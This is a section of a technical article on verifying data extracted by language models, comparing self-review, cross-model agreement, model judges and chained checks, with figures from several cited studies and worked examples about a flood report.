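Hiding the first answer doesn't remove the association from training that may have produced it. If the model is asked afresh where Santa Rosa is, it will probably answer "California" again, and the matching answers will look like confirmation. A question such as "Which words in the report name the region?" is safer because the model has to go back to the text.

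### Three prompts on 36 medical studies

*Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, published in April 2026, is the most direct test of a general review on extraction. The test covered 36 studies that a Japanese guideline group had used for five clinical questions about sepsis. ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro extracted 14 background items per study, such as study design and patient characteristics, and 208 outcome values in all, such as deaths. Two reviewers compared the results with data that people had extracted.

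Each model was tested with three prompts: the plain instruction, the same instruction preceded by "Let's think step by step", and a self-reflection version. The self-reflection version followed the plain instruction with "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer", then told the model to improve its answer accordingly. The table shows the average share of background items counted as error-free over three sessions. This is a lenient measure, because an item could count as error-free if about 80% of its information was right.

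| Model | Plain | Step by step | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 81.6% | 82.2% | 85.0% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 92.4% | 91.0% | 93.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 90.2% | 89.2% | 91.7% |

Results were 1 to 3 points better with self-reflection, which is within the variation between sessions. In the first session, ChatGPT-4o made more background errors with self-reflection (93) than without it (79).

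For outcomes, the average accuracy with the plain prompt was 64.4% for ChatGPT-4o, 80.7% for Claude and 27.8% for Gemini. Self-reflection lifted Gemini to 63.0%. The error counts from the first session show a less favourable result for the other two models:

| Model | Outcome errors, plain | Step by step | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 77 | 80 | 91 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 31 | 38 | 47 |
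| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 143 | 136 | 80 |

With self-reflection, Gemini left out 73 values instead of 136, which accounts for almost all of its improvement. The number of incorrect values stayed at five. Claude and ChatGPT-4o each left out 15 more values than they did without self-reflection.

Incorrect and fabricated data both count as plausible but wrong values. Across the three models and both kinds of data, the first session produced 100 such values with the plain prompt, 100 with the step-by-step prompt and 81 with self-reflection. Fifteen of the 19 fewer errors were in Gemini's background data, where fabricated values fell from 11 to one. Self-reflection helped there, but there's little sign that it helped elsewhere. It also took 1.7 to 2.7 times as long as the plain prompt.

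The researchers ran the extractions with these models in May and June 2024, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison on newer ones. Many current models write out their reasoning before answering and may already recheck some values as they do, which would leave fewer errors for a separate review to find.

### Narrower questions

The yes/no check goes back at least to *GPT-NER* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2023), which used GPT-3 to mark names of people, places and organisations in text. In the headline "Rare Hendrix song sells for $17", the model marked "Hendrix" as a location. The researchers therefore added a second prompt for each marked word, which asked whether the word was a location in that sentence and required a yes or no.

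On a standard set of news articles, the check raised F1 from 89.97 to 90.62, or to 90.91 with worked examples in the checking prompt. Based on the published precision and recall, the version with examples left about 11% fewer wrong names. F1 gains on the other four datasets were also below one point when the system used its best method of choosing examples.

Even this small gain may not all come from the check. Recall rose from 91.4% to 92.1%, but a check that only removes names can't find any that the model missed. Some of the difference must therefore have another source, such as variation between runs.

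A review seems to do better when each prompt looks for one kind of mistake. In *Scaling Performance and Low-Resource Annotation with Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2026) had a model mark names in texts on five subjects, with 100 human-labelled examples in the prompt. Average F1 was 79.44 without a review, 80.50 with a general review, and 81.85 with three separate prompts that looked for names that should not have been marked, names the model had missed, and names with the wrong type. Those three prompts also contained examples of errors with their corrections, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from splitting the task. For the flood record, the equivalent would be a prompt that looks only for values the report doesn't establish and includes an example of a region that a model had inferred from a famous town.

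### Can a review add information?

The main argument against self-review is that the model rereads the same text with the same knowledge, so a second pass gives it no new way to recognize a wrong value. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) offers evidence from questions about chemical properties. With chain-of-verification and no outside tools, the share of wrong answers among those the model gave went from 21.7% to 18.8% for molecules and from 5.8% to 6.0% for crystals. With a correction for how the grading program read minus signs, the share went from 31.3% to 29.5% for questions about formation energy. The paper concludes that the model "cannot supply the external reference value it lacks".

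That argument is strongest when a model answers from memory. In extraction, the source text is in the prompt, and a second reading can pick up words the model overlooked. A model that gave 12 May as the date of the flood can correct the date without new facts, because "last weekend" is in the report. It also doesn't need to know where Santa Rosa is to see that the report names no region.

The other reply is that checking an answer can be easier than producing one. In a SAT logic puzzle, finding values that satisfy a long list of conditions is hard, but testing a proposed solution only means going through the list. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, 2026) had five models answer such puzzles, difficult reasoning questions and expert exam questions, then revise their answers. They recorded how often a revision turned a wrong answer right and how often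 it turned a right answer wrong. The table converts some of their results into shares of the initially wrong or initially right answers.

| Model and task | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT puzzles | 74% | 0% | 75.6% → 93.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, multiple-choice reasoning | 20% | 38% | 35.0% → 34.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, SAT puzzles | 100% | 0% | 97.0% → 100% |
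| Gemini 3 Pro, multiple-choice reasoning | 25% | 3% | 84.0% → 85.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, expert exam | 16% | 27% | 34.2% → 35.4% |

Revision changed at most 2.1% of all answers from right to wrong for any model on the puzzles, but up to 13.25% on the other tasks. On multiple-choice reasoning, Claude Haiku changed more than a third of its right answers to wrong ones, yet its accuracy hardly moved. An evaluation that reports only accuracy before and after a review would not show these changes.

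None of these tasks is extraction, and extraction fields probably fall between the extremes. Asking whether a sentence gives the date of the flood is close to checking a condition, while asking whether something is the main cause of the accident is closer to answering the original question again.

*Metadata Extraction Leveraging Large Language Models* (Han and Jalagam, 2025) gives the best support, from extraction itself, for the idea that checking an answer is easier than producing one. The system extracted eight fields, such as the parties and the expiry date, from legal contracts. A grading model then received the contract and the extracted values and returned corrections. The extracted values matched the reference 73.3% of the time, and the grader's values matched it 80.5% of the time. On hard cases, the match rate was 61.1% for the extracted values and 76.6% for the grader's.

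The paper also reports that the grader agreed with the extractor on 86.3% of values, which limits how many right values it can have made wrong. The grader changed the other 13.7%, for a net gain of 7.2 points, so changes to 6.5% of the values added nothing to the net gain. At most half of these, or 3.25 points, can be right values made wrong, because each one cancels a correction that is also counted in the 6.5. The grader therefore corrected between 27% and 39% of the wrong values and made at most 4.4% of the right ones wrong.

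This result warrants caution because Han and Jalagam work for Box, which sells such a system, and because they don't name the grading model. If that model was stronger than the extractor, the gain shows the value of a better model rather than of self-review. When they instead ran the extraction a second time, with the first results in the prompt, to fill in missing values, F1 rose by only 0.01 to 0.02.

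### When a review does more harm than good

Whether a review helps depends on how good the extraction was to begin with. With e again as the share of wrong values at the start, let r be the share of wrong values that the review corrects, and s the share of right values that it spoils. After the review, the share of wrong values is

e(1 − r) + (1 − e)s,

so the review reduces errors only if er > (1 − e)s. Suppose a review corrects 40% of wrong values and spoils 3% of right ones. If 30% of the values were wrong at the start, the error rate falls to 20.1%. If only 5% were wrong, it rises to 5.9%, because there are so many more right values to spoil. A review that works on a weak extraction can therefore damage a good one.

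It's safer to use the model's review only to flag values, and to keep each original value until someone has checked it. If the model wrongly rejects a correct value, the result is then a false alarm instead of a new error.

Having the model review its answer repeatedly doesn't make the review more reliable. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) found that models' judgements of their own answers became less reliable over successive rounds, partly because the easier problems had already dropped out. Larger models weren't consistently better at judging their own answers.

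Stronger models may also leave errors that are harder to correct. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that weaker models corrected their own mistakes on maths problems 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger one. It suggests that a weak model makes many shallow slips, while a strong model's remaining errors are deeper. Similarly, Tan and colleagues found that errors which repeat in every run don't become rarer as models grow. The results of Stav and colleagues only partly support the idea that stronger models' errors are harder to correct. Gemini 3 Pro corrected a larger share of its errors than Claude Haiku did on multiple-choice reasoning, but a smaller share on open-ended reasoning.

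*The Calibration Floor* (2026) reports that apparent self-correction in models of up to 12 billion parameters came mostly from repairs to the format. The first answer had the right content in a form that the scoring program couldn't read, and the revision made it readable. For example, if a model changes "two dead" to 2 in a field for whole numbers, its score rises even though its reading of the report is the same. A fair test of self-review on extraction should therefore start from records that already fit the schema.

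### Training a model to check itself

Instead of asking for a review in the prompt, developers can train a model to carry one out before it answers. Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, did this with a method called VeriFY. They built training examples from trivia questions in five steps:

1. The model answers the question.
2. A larger model writes a checking question, for instance by rephrasing the original or asking about something the answer implies.
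3. The model answers the checking question without seeing its first answer.
4. With the checking question and its answer in view, the model answers the original question again.
5. The larger model judges whether the two answers to the original question agree. If they don't, the example ends with the model declining to answer.

Some of these examples contain false answers, which ordinary training would teach the model to repeat. To prevent this, the researchers kept the false answers in the model's context but did not train it to produce them. After training, the model writes the whole check by itself.

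VeriFY cut factual errors by 9.7% to 53.3% and reduced recall by 0.4% to 5.7%, according to the paper's summary. Recall here means the share of questions a model still answers, out of those it can answer correctly. The detailed results on trivia show larger cuts in errors and a somewhat larger loss of recall. The table gives the results as shares of all questions, for four mid-sized models and one version of the method.

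| Model | Wrong answers, before → after | Right answers, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 22.0% → 10.0% | 77.0% → 74.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.8% → 9.7% | 79.9% → 75.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.2% → 10.5% | 67.1% → 61.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 23.1% → 7.2% | 76.8% → 70.9% |

Wrong answers fell by between 34% and 69%. The models declined to answer 6% to 11% of the questions they had previously got right. For Gemma-2-9B, comparing several runs and declining when the runs disagreed did almost as well, with 11.3% wrong and 74.0% right.

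VeriFY is evidence against the claim that a model has no information it can use to check its own answer. The trained models had no access to outside facts, so they must have used signs of their own uncertainty. Those signs seem to be partly specific to a model family. Qwen2.5-7B, when trained on examples generated by Gemma-2-9B, almost never declined to answer, and its precision rose only from 67.6% to 69.2%.

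However, the method is weak against errors that a model makes consistently. The researchers discarded every example in which a wrong answer passed the consistency check, so the models were given no examples of such errors.

All the questions called for answers from memory, which is a serious limit for extraction. A model trained this way checks whether a fact is true rather than whether the text supports it. If the Santa Rosa in the report happens to be the one in California, the model could check "California" with several questions, get consistent answers, and keep a value that the report never established. An equivalent for extraction would need checking questions about the text, and training examples in which a true value is still the wrong one to enter.

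### Checking where a photograph was taken

*GeoContext* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested five recent models on checking locations, using photographs instead of text. The models saw street photographs from 30 cities, each paired with a place name. They had to say whether the photograph was taken within 150 m of that place and give a confidence between 0 and 1. The false claims named places 150 m to 6 km away.

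Accuracy would be misleading here, since a model that always says no rejects every false claim. The researchers therefore calculated

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the share of true claims the model accepts, F is the share of false claims it accepts, and z converts a share into standard deviations on the normal curve. A d′ of 0 means that the model accepts true and false claims equally often. A model that accepts 69% of true claims and 31% of false ones has a d′ of about 1, which the researchers treat as the minimum for usable discrimination.

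| Model | True claims accepted | d′, false place 150–300 m away | d′, false place 3–6 km away | False acceptances with confidence of 0.8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 93.5% | 0.68 | 2.36 | 97.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.2% | 0.32 | 1.95 | 9.8% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 44.4% | 0.51 | 1.13 | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 70.4% | 0.24 | 1.07 | 99.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.7% | 0.22 | 0.82 | 65.0% |

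No model could reliably tell the true place from one a street away. Gemini did best, but its d′ of 0.68 implies that it accepted roughly 80% of the claims wrong by 150 to 300 m. Across all distances and models, 83.8% of false acceptances had a confidence of at least 0.8. Claude Opus 5 was the exception, so filtering by confidence might work for that model but not for the others.

The models did use the photographs. When Zhang and Wang replaced the photograph with one from another continent, the models accepted only 5.0% of the claims, and they accepted none when the replacement was a plain grey image.

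We can't use an image test to estimate how often a model would miss a wrong place extracted from text. A photograph of an ordinary street may contain nothing that distinguishes it from the next street, whereas a report often names the town, and the model only has to read it. The researchers also supplied the claims, so the test measures checking without the influence of the model's own earlier answer. The pattern of errors may carry over to text, with models rejecting distant places more easily than near ones and often accepting a near miss with high confidence.

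Checks against written documents have gone much better. In *AtomCite* (2026), models from the Gemini, Claude and GPT families checked whether the cited page of a document supported a claim. They acted on 97.2% to 98.6% of 1,909 wrong citations and left 88.0% to 94.7% of 450 supported claims alone. But when they proposed a different page, it was right only 51% to 59% of the time, which is another reason to have the model flag values without overwriting them.

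In a companion test, Zhang and Wang gave models a true but imprecise hint that a photograph came from near a named place, then asked for the exact location. Warning the models that the hint might be wrong made them repeat it less often at all sites. The warning raised accuracy by 3.9 percentage points at sites that the models could usually recognise without a hint, and by a negligible 0.5 points elsewhere. Requiring the models to list the visual evidence first made no significant difference at either kind of site.

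The same limit applies to the flood record. Warning the model to distrust its first answer can help it correct the date, because the report contains "last weekend". But the report contains nothing better than California for the region, so the review can correct that value only if the schema allows null.

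## Does a second, different model catch what the first one missed?

A model that reviews its own answer applies the same associations it used the first time. A model from another developer was trained differently, so it may link Santa Rosa to California less strongly, or pick up "last weekend" where the first model returned "Tuesday". A cross-model check relies on these differences and catches many errors, but two models often get the same fields wrong, and sometimes they return the same wrong value.

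### Three ways to use a second model

In independent extraction, each model receives the text and the schema but not the other model's record. A program then compares the two records field by field and flags any differences. It flags the date if one model dates the flood to 12 May and the other to 9 May, but it doesn't flag the region if both put Santa Rosa in California.

A judge instead receives the text and the finished record, and decides whether the text supports each value. It might reject "California" even if it would have extracted the same value itself, because "Does the report establish this?" is a narrower question than "Which region is it?" But the judge has already seen the suggested answer, which may make it more likely to agree. Han and Jalagam tested a judge of this kind for legal contracts that gives each field a score between 0 and 1 and a corrected value.

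*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) proposes a cheaper variant in which the judge writes nothing. The second model reads the prompt and the first model's answer, and the software records the probability p that it gives to each of the answer's n tokens. A common summary is the perplexity,

exp(−(1/n) Σ log p).

If the second model gives every token in the first model's answer a probability of 0.5, the answer's perplexity is 2. If it gives every token a probability of 0.01, the perplexity is 100, and the software flags the answer. This check takes one pass through the second model, but it works only if that model's interface provides token probabilities.

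In the remaining design, both models extract values independently. Where they disagree, each model receives the text again with the other's answer and either keeps or changes its own.

### When do two answers count as the same?

The result of comparing two models, like a model's score, depends on what counts as a match. In *From API to Action*, Young, Fonseca and Poston (2026) had o4-mini-high, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick extract details from the registry entries of 67 clinical trials. All the trials tested a weak electric current applied through the scalp on people with Parkinson's disease. Each model answered once per trial. A specialist in brain stimulation annotated all 67 entries from the same text. A second researcher independently coded 20 of them and agreed with the specialist on every field.

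Pairs of models agreed on the target brain region only 48.6% of the time when a program compared their exact strings. Much of the disagreement was about wording. For example, one model would write "M1" and another "primary motor cortex", which are the same place. When the program also counted synonyms from a fixed list as matches, agreement rose to 97.0%, close to the models' average accuracy of 95.5% against the specialist's annotations.

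But those two agreement figures cover different trials. The 48.6% comes from the 33 trials that named a target, and the 97.0% comes from all 67, including those where the models could agree that there was no target to extract. On the 33 trials alone, agreement rose to 93.9%, and accuracy was 90.9%. Synonyms therefore account for nearly all of the increase, but agreed blanks raise the final figure slightly. *From Papers to Property Tables* (2026) also counts a value missing from both records as a match. It reports that two models agreed on 89.3% of values stated directly in materials papers. Counting agreed values and agreed blanks separately gives a better idea of how far to trust the values in a table.

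Without the synonym list, a comparison would have flagged about half of the named targets, even though most of those flagged were correct. But a list that merges too many names can hide errors. Merging "USA" with "United States" is safe, but merging "Santa Rosa" with "Santa Rosa, California" would treat a supported place and an unsupported guess as the same answer.

Some disagreements remain under any reasonable rule even though neither model is wrong. In *Unlocking Criminal Court Decisions* (2026), models differed over whether erratic driving counted as a sign of suspected intoxication or as a traffic violation, and so did the human annotators. The remedy is to define the category more clearly. In the same paper, repeated runs of one model generally agreed with each other more than different models did, so a second model can expose problems that rerunning the first would miss.

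### One mistake in four records

Young and colleagues also asked whether the stimulation was non-invasive. All four models agreed every time, but in one trial they were all wrong. That trial combined the scalp current with focused ultrasound and deep brain stimulation, which requires electrodes implanted in the brain. Each model labeled the stimulation "non-invasive" and quoted as evidence the sentence that named the implanted device. Neither comparing the models' answers nor searching the text for the quotation would have flagged the error.

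The models averaged 96.6% accuracy on this field even though they missed the only invasive treatment in the collection. Answering "non-invasive" every time would score 98.5% (66 out of 67), and Llama did exactly that. The other models scored lower only because they left one or two more trials without a usable answer.

Macro-F1 exposes the problem because it is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each possible answer. F1 was about 0.98 for "non-invasive" and 0 for "invasive", so macro-F1 was 0.49. One trial is far too few to show how often models overlook an implant. But the rare answer is often the one a user is looking for, and both accuracy and agreement can be very high while every model misses it.

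The results for session length contain another shared error. In the 19 trials with a comparable duration, o4-mini-high and Claude matched the specialist every time. The published averages imply that Gemini was wrong in one trial, by 13 minutes, and that Llama gave the same wrong duration. Llama was also off by 33 minutes in another trial. Comparing Gemini with Llama would have missed the shared error, but comparing either one with Claude would have flagged it.

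### How much is agreement worth?

Let e₁ and e₂ be the two models' error rates, b the share of fields on which both are wrong, and s the share on which both give the same wrong value. Both models are right on 1 − e₁ − e₂ + b of the fields, so the residual error among agreed values is

s / (1 − e₁ − e₂ + b + s).

Suppose each model is wrong on 10% of fields. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of fields, and they give the same wrong value in perhaps half of those cases. If both models tend to get the same fields wrong, they might both be wrong on 6% of fields and give the same wrong value in 60% of those cases. In the last two rows of the table, the comparison is used as a check on one model's values.

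| | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both models wrong | 1% | 6% |
| Same wrong value | 0.5% | 3.6% |
| Both models right | 81% | 86% |
| Residual error among agreed values | 0.6% | 4.0% |
| Catch rate | 95% | 64% |
| False alarm rate | 10% | 4.4% |

The residual error is more than six times as high in the correlated case, although each model is exactly as accurate as before. The correlated pair also agrees more often (89.6% of fields instead of 81.5%) and raises fewer false alarms. Someone with no reference record and only the agreement rate to go on would probably choose the correlated pair, even though it leaves more errors undetected.

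Two different models can make errors on many of the same fields. In *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026) had both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro extract 48 fields from each of eight papers on repeat knee-ligament surgery in children. Of the 384 fields, GPT-5.2 got 25 wrong and Gemini got 21 wrong. Both models were wrong on 15 fields, compared with about 1.4 expected if their errors were independent (25 × 21/384).

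The published counts don't show in how many of those 15 cases the models gave the same wrong answer. The error rate among fully agreed values could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 4.5% (15 out of 330), leaving aside answers that were partly right. The paper's headline claim is that at least one of the models was fully right on 95.1% of fields, but its own table adds up to 339 fields, or 88.3%. On the other 45, choosing between the two answers could not have produced a fully correct value.

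### Letting the models see each other's answers

Khan, Ayub and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative large language models for automated data extraction in living systematic reviews*, tested a comparison followed by an exchange of criticism. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, both now old, extracted data from publications on prostate cancer trials. The results for the 17 publications in the test set were:

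| Answers | Number | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Models agreed at once | 342 | 94% |
| Models disagreed | 49 | GPT-4 Turbo 41%, Claude 3 Opus 50% |
| Agreed after the exchange | 25 | 76% |
| Still disagreed | 24 | GPT-4 Turbo 18%, Claude 3 Opus 45% |

Agreement was clearly informative. Treated as a check on one model's answers, the comparison had a catch rate of roughly 58% for GPT-4 Turbo and 54% for Claude, with false alarm rates of 6 to 7%. (These are estimates, since the published accuracies are averages across publications.)

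The comparison worked better on plausible but wrong values than those catch rates suggest. When the models agreed, precision was 1.00 and recall 0.92, so almost all the remaining errors were omissions, where both models had overlooked something in the publication. The models had hardly ever invented or misread the same value.

The 76% figure overstates how much the exchange helped, because it covers only the answers on which the models came to agree, and those were probably the easier ones. Over all 49 disputed answers, Claude's accuracy rose from 50% to about 61% and GPT-4 Turbo's from 41% to about 48%. If the software accepted the new agreements, people would review 24 answers instead of 49, but about six more wrong answers would pass, and the residual error would rise from 6% to about 7%.

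Models can also agree after an exchange because one adopts the other's answer too readily, much as Gemma 3 gave too much weight to contrary advice in the latitude experiment. It therefore seems wise to label values that the models agreed on only after an exchange, and to check a larger share of them than of the values they agreed on from the start.

### Do models from different developers make the same mistakes?

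Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the wrong answers of several hundred models. In a dataset with 71 models and four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. In a larger dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

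More accurate models were more likely to choose the same wrong option. According to the researchers' regression on the four-option questions, two models of average accuracy from different companies would do so 60% of the time. For two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure was about 74%. Having the same developer added only about two percentage points, but in the larger dataset it added 6.6 points, and having the same architecture added 7.6.

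This finding concerns the cases in which both models are wrong, and better models have fewer of those. If two weak models are both wrong on 20% of fields and give the same wrong value in 60% of those cases, they share an error on 12% of fields. If two strong models are both wrong on 5% of fields and give the same wrong value in 75% of those cases, they share an error on fewer than 4%. The stronger pair still produces the better table, but comparing the two models exposes a smaller fraction of their remaining errors. Mistakes in the answer key could also explain part of the pattern, because when the key is wrong, two good models that both give the right answer are counted as making the same error.

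*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) found even closer overlap in errors. It tested 15 models on 305 four-option questions, which they had to answer from memory. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%.

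The researchers' conclusion that majority voting does not help is too strong. The vote beat 11 of the 15 models and scored well above their average of 74.6%, so it would be a reasonable choice for someone who didn't know which model was best. It lost to Gemini, the best model, because the weaker models' votes counted equally and those models tended to make the same mistakes as one another.

At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, which the researchers take as a sign that the group knows far more than the vote can recover. But 15 models guessing at random would produce at least one right answer on 98.7% of four-option questions (1 − 0.75¹⁵), so the figure is very weak evidence of what the models know.

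Neither study used extraction, and multiple-choice questions make shared errors more likely because a question with four options has only three wrong answers. A free field for a date or a death toll allows thousands of wrong values, so two misreadings will seldom match by chance. Tan and colleagues also found that different models seldom repeated the same error.

In extraction, however, the plausible wrong values often come from the text. The flood report contains only two time expressions, so if two models both misdate the flood, they will probably both choose 12 May. A closed list of countries works much like a multiple-choice question, and a yes/no field such as "non-invasive" has only one wrong answer. Comparing models is therefore likely to catch more errors in fields with many plausible wrong values than in fields with two or three.

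### Several models or several runs?

*Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (Romanov, Bax and Niederer, 2026) compared taking five answers per field from one model with taking one answer from each of five models. The models judged whether ten papers on brain organoids (small, lab-grown pieces of brain tissue) met each of 23 reporting criteria. The researchers scored the answers against those of two human reviewers, using only the cases where the reviewers agreed.

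A majority vote over five runs of one model matched the reviewers 89.2% of the time, compared with 92.1% for one run each of three different models and 93.3% for one run each of five. Switching from five runs of one model to five models removed about 38% of the mismatches with a similar number of calls. The test used only yes-or-no questions and left out the most disputable ones, because it covered just the 79% on which the reviewers had agreed. This is compatible with the result on Colombian law, because a vote across models can be more accurate than a typical model run five times and still less accurate than the best model in the group.

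Different models can also expose errors in a reference record. In another part of the study, seven models extracted measurements of how calcium binds to a heart protein, and the researchers compared the results with a table published in 2006. In several places, nearly all the models differed from the table in the same way. The table contained a wrong conversion factor, a wrong temperature, and magnesium values attached to the wrong measurements. When many models agree with each other but not with the reference, it is worth checking the source before counting them as wrong.

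### Choosing models that fail differently

The most direct way to choose a second model is to run several candidates on a sample with known answers and count their shared errors. Sometimes no such sample exists. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to use models' ordinary writing to predict which ones fail together. They collected about 50 responses from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts, then used a file compressor to measure how similar the responses were.

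The idea is that a compressor saves space by reusing patterns. If two responses share many patterns, compressing them together takes little more room than compressing one alone. With C(x) as the compressed size of response x, and C(xy) as the size of the two joined together, the distance is

[C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y)).

If two responses compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and to 700 bytes together, their distance is (700 − 400)/500 = 0.6. The researchers shuffled the bytes of every response and measured the distances again. They then removed the part of the original distance that could be predicted from the shuffled texts, which left a measure of how differently two models order their text.

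Pairs of models that were farther apart on this measure were less likely to give the same wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. The correlation averaged −0.216 after controlling for the models' accuracy and for similarity in the meaning of their responses, and it was negative on all ten benchmarks. Shared failure beyond chance was 48% lower in the most distant fifth of pairs than in the closest fifth.

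A correlation of that size leaves most of the variation unexplained, and Tieman and Markou didn't test whether a group of distant models gives better results than a group of close ones. The measure could help narrow a long list of candidates, but even a small labelled sample from the user's own documents would be better evidence.

### Models as judges

The test of judges closest to extraction comes from Amazon. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) had models check whether a product description supported a stated attribute. For example, a laptop stand description that mentions a "Silver Finish" supports the colour silver, contradicts black, and leaves a weight of 1.2 kg open. The researchers generated 12,726 such labelled cases in four languages, then had seven models vote on the right label for each. Each model used three differently worded prompts, which made 21 votes per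 case.

The majority contradicted 1,416 of the labels, and an expert found that 946 of those were indeed wrong. The expert also checked a sample of labels that the majority had accepted, from which the researchers estimate that 2.4% of accepted labels were wrong. Together these figures imply a catch rate of about 78% and a false alarm rate of 4%. Once the expert had corrected the labels that the vote flagged, the share of wrong labels in the whole set fell from 9.5% to 2.1%. (The paper gives a precision of 98.0% for spotting bad labels, but the expert upheld 470 of the 1,416 that the vote had flagged, which implies 67%.)

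Accepting a value that the text doesn't support is the most harmful mistake for a database, and it accounted for 235 of the vote's 630 known errors. A product description written around one attribute is also easier to judge than a report with several places and dates. Still, the whole exercise cost $290, about two cents per case.

Twenty-one votes contain much less evidence than the number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses a formula from survey statistics to estimate how many independent votes a group of k judges is worth:

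effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where φ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. Kohli had nine models from seven families judge entailment between pairs of sentences, the same test that can show whether a passage supports a value. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine were worth about 2.2 votes. However many judges with that correlation vote, the total can't exceed 1/φ, or about 2.6. The 21 votes at Amazon were also worth about 2.6.

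When all nine of Kohli's judges gave the same verdict, they were right only 90.9% of the time, and the vote beat the best single judge on only one dataset, by 0.2 points. However, the sentences were unusually hard. They came from a collection with 100 human judgements per item, and many of the items had divided the annotators, so some of the judges' "errors" were views that a good number of people held. At Amazon, the expert checked 100 unanimous verdicts and overturned none. Unanimity seems to be strong evidence on clear cases and much weaker evidence on ambiguous ones.

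Using different models helps more than rewording the prompt. Scarinci and colleagues got 91.8% accuracy with three votes from three model families, and 89.9% with three votes from one family using three prompts. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that differences in family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the errors its ten judges shared, and estimated that the ten were equivalent to 3.5 independent judges.

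A judge can also favour answers from related models. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four families of older open models choose between pairs of written answers. Judges supported answers from their own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more than judges from other families supported the same answers, so the difference can't arise just because one family writes better. *CAREBench* (2026) found modest leniency of the same kind among Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 when they judged whether responses were acceptable. In *Play Favorites* (2025), GPT and Claude judges favoured their own families, but Llama and Mistral judges did not.

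Familiar wording may explain much of this favouritism. Awuni and colleagues found that text from the judge's own model family was about twice as predictable to it per token, and that controlling for predictability reduced the effect by 61%. A bare value such as "California" has little style to recognise, so favouritism probably matters less in extraction than in judging essays. It could matter more if the judge also reads the first model's explanation.

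The greater danger is that both models make the same error. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark another's and found that the judge overrated weaker models, especially related ones, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It also underrated stronger models, because it rejected correct answers to questions it had got wrong. A weak model checking a strong extractor would therefore raise many false alarms.

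Even a capable judge can report errors that aren't there. In *Supporting System Testing with a Multi-Agent LLM-based Framework for Knowledge Graph Extraction* (2026), a judge checked details extracted from technical documents on network switches. Some of its disagreements with human evaluators came from reporting errors that didn't exist, and only two came from missing real ones.

In *Chain-of-Models* (2026), a reviewer model from the same family raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-72B from 66.5% to 74.0% on factual questions that contained a misleading appeal to authority. A reviewer from another family did better on three of the four kinds of misleading cue tested, but the best outside reviewer varied by cue. For a table of floods, this suggests testing two or three candidate reviewers on a sample of each field that includes some values known to be wrong, before relying on any of them.

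## What do several checks in sequence achieve, and what is left for people?

Developers often run several checks in sequence, so each one examines only the values that passed the earlier ones. How much another check helps depends on which errors are left. If it misses the same kinds of error as the previous check, it removes few wrong values and still rejects correct ones.

### Adding a second check

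In the earlier example, a check flagged 70 of 100 wrong values and 45 of 900 correct ones. It let through 885 values, of which 30 were wrong. Suppose a second check with the same 5% false alarm rate examines those 885.

| | Catches 70% of the remaining errors | Catches 20% of the remaining errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong values flagged | 21 | 6 |
| Correct values flagged | 43 | 43 |
| Wrong values left | 9 | 24 |
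| Correct values left | 812 | 812 |
| Residual error | 1.1% | 2.9% |

The better result is plausible if the two checks work differently, for example if a program compares repeated runs and a different model then tests whether the text supports each value. If the same model produces the repeated runs and then reviews its own answer, "California" could pass both checks, which makes the worse result plausible.

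Either way, the two checks flag 88 of the 900 correct values (45 + 43), or nearly 10%. If the software replaces flagged values with null, all 88 become omissions. If each of k checks has a false alarm rate of f, the share of correct values that pass them all is (1 − f)ᵏ. At the 5% rate here, five checks would lose 23% of the correct values.

The share of wrong values that pass every check is (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂)…, where each c is a check's catch rate on the errors that reach it. A developer who measures a check on unfiltered extractions will usually overestimate the catch rate it will have later in the sequence, because the earlier checks remove the easier errors.

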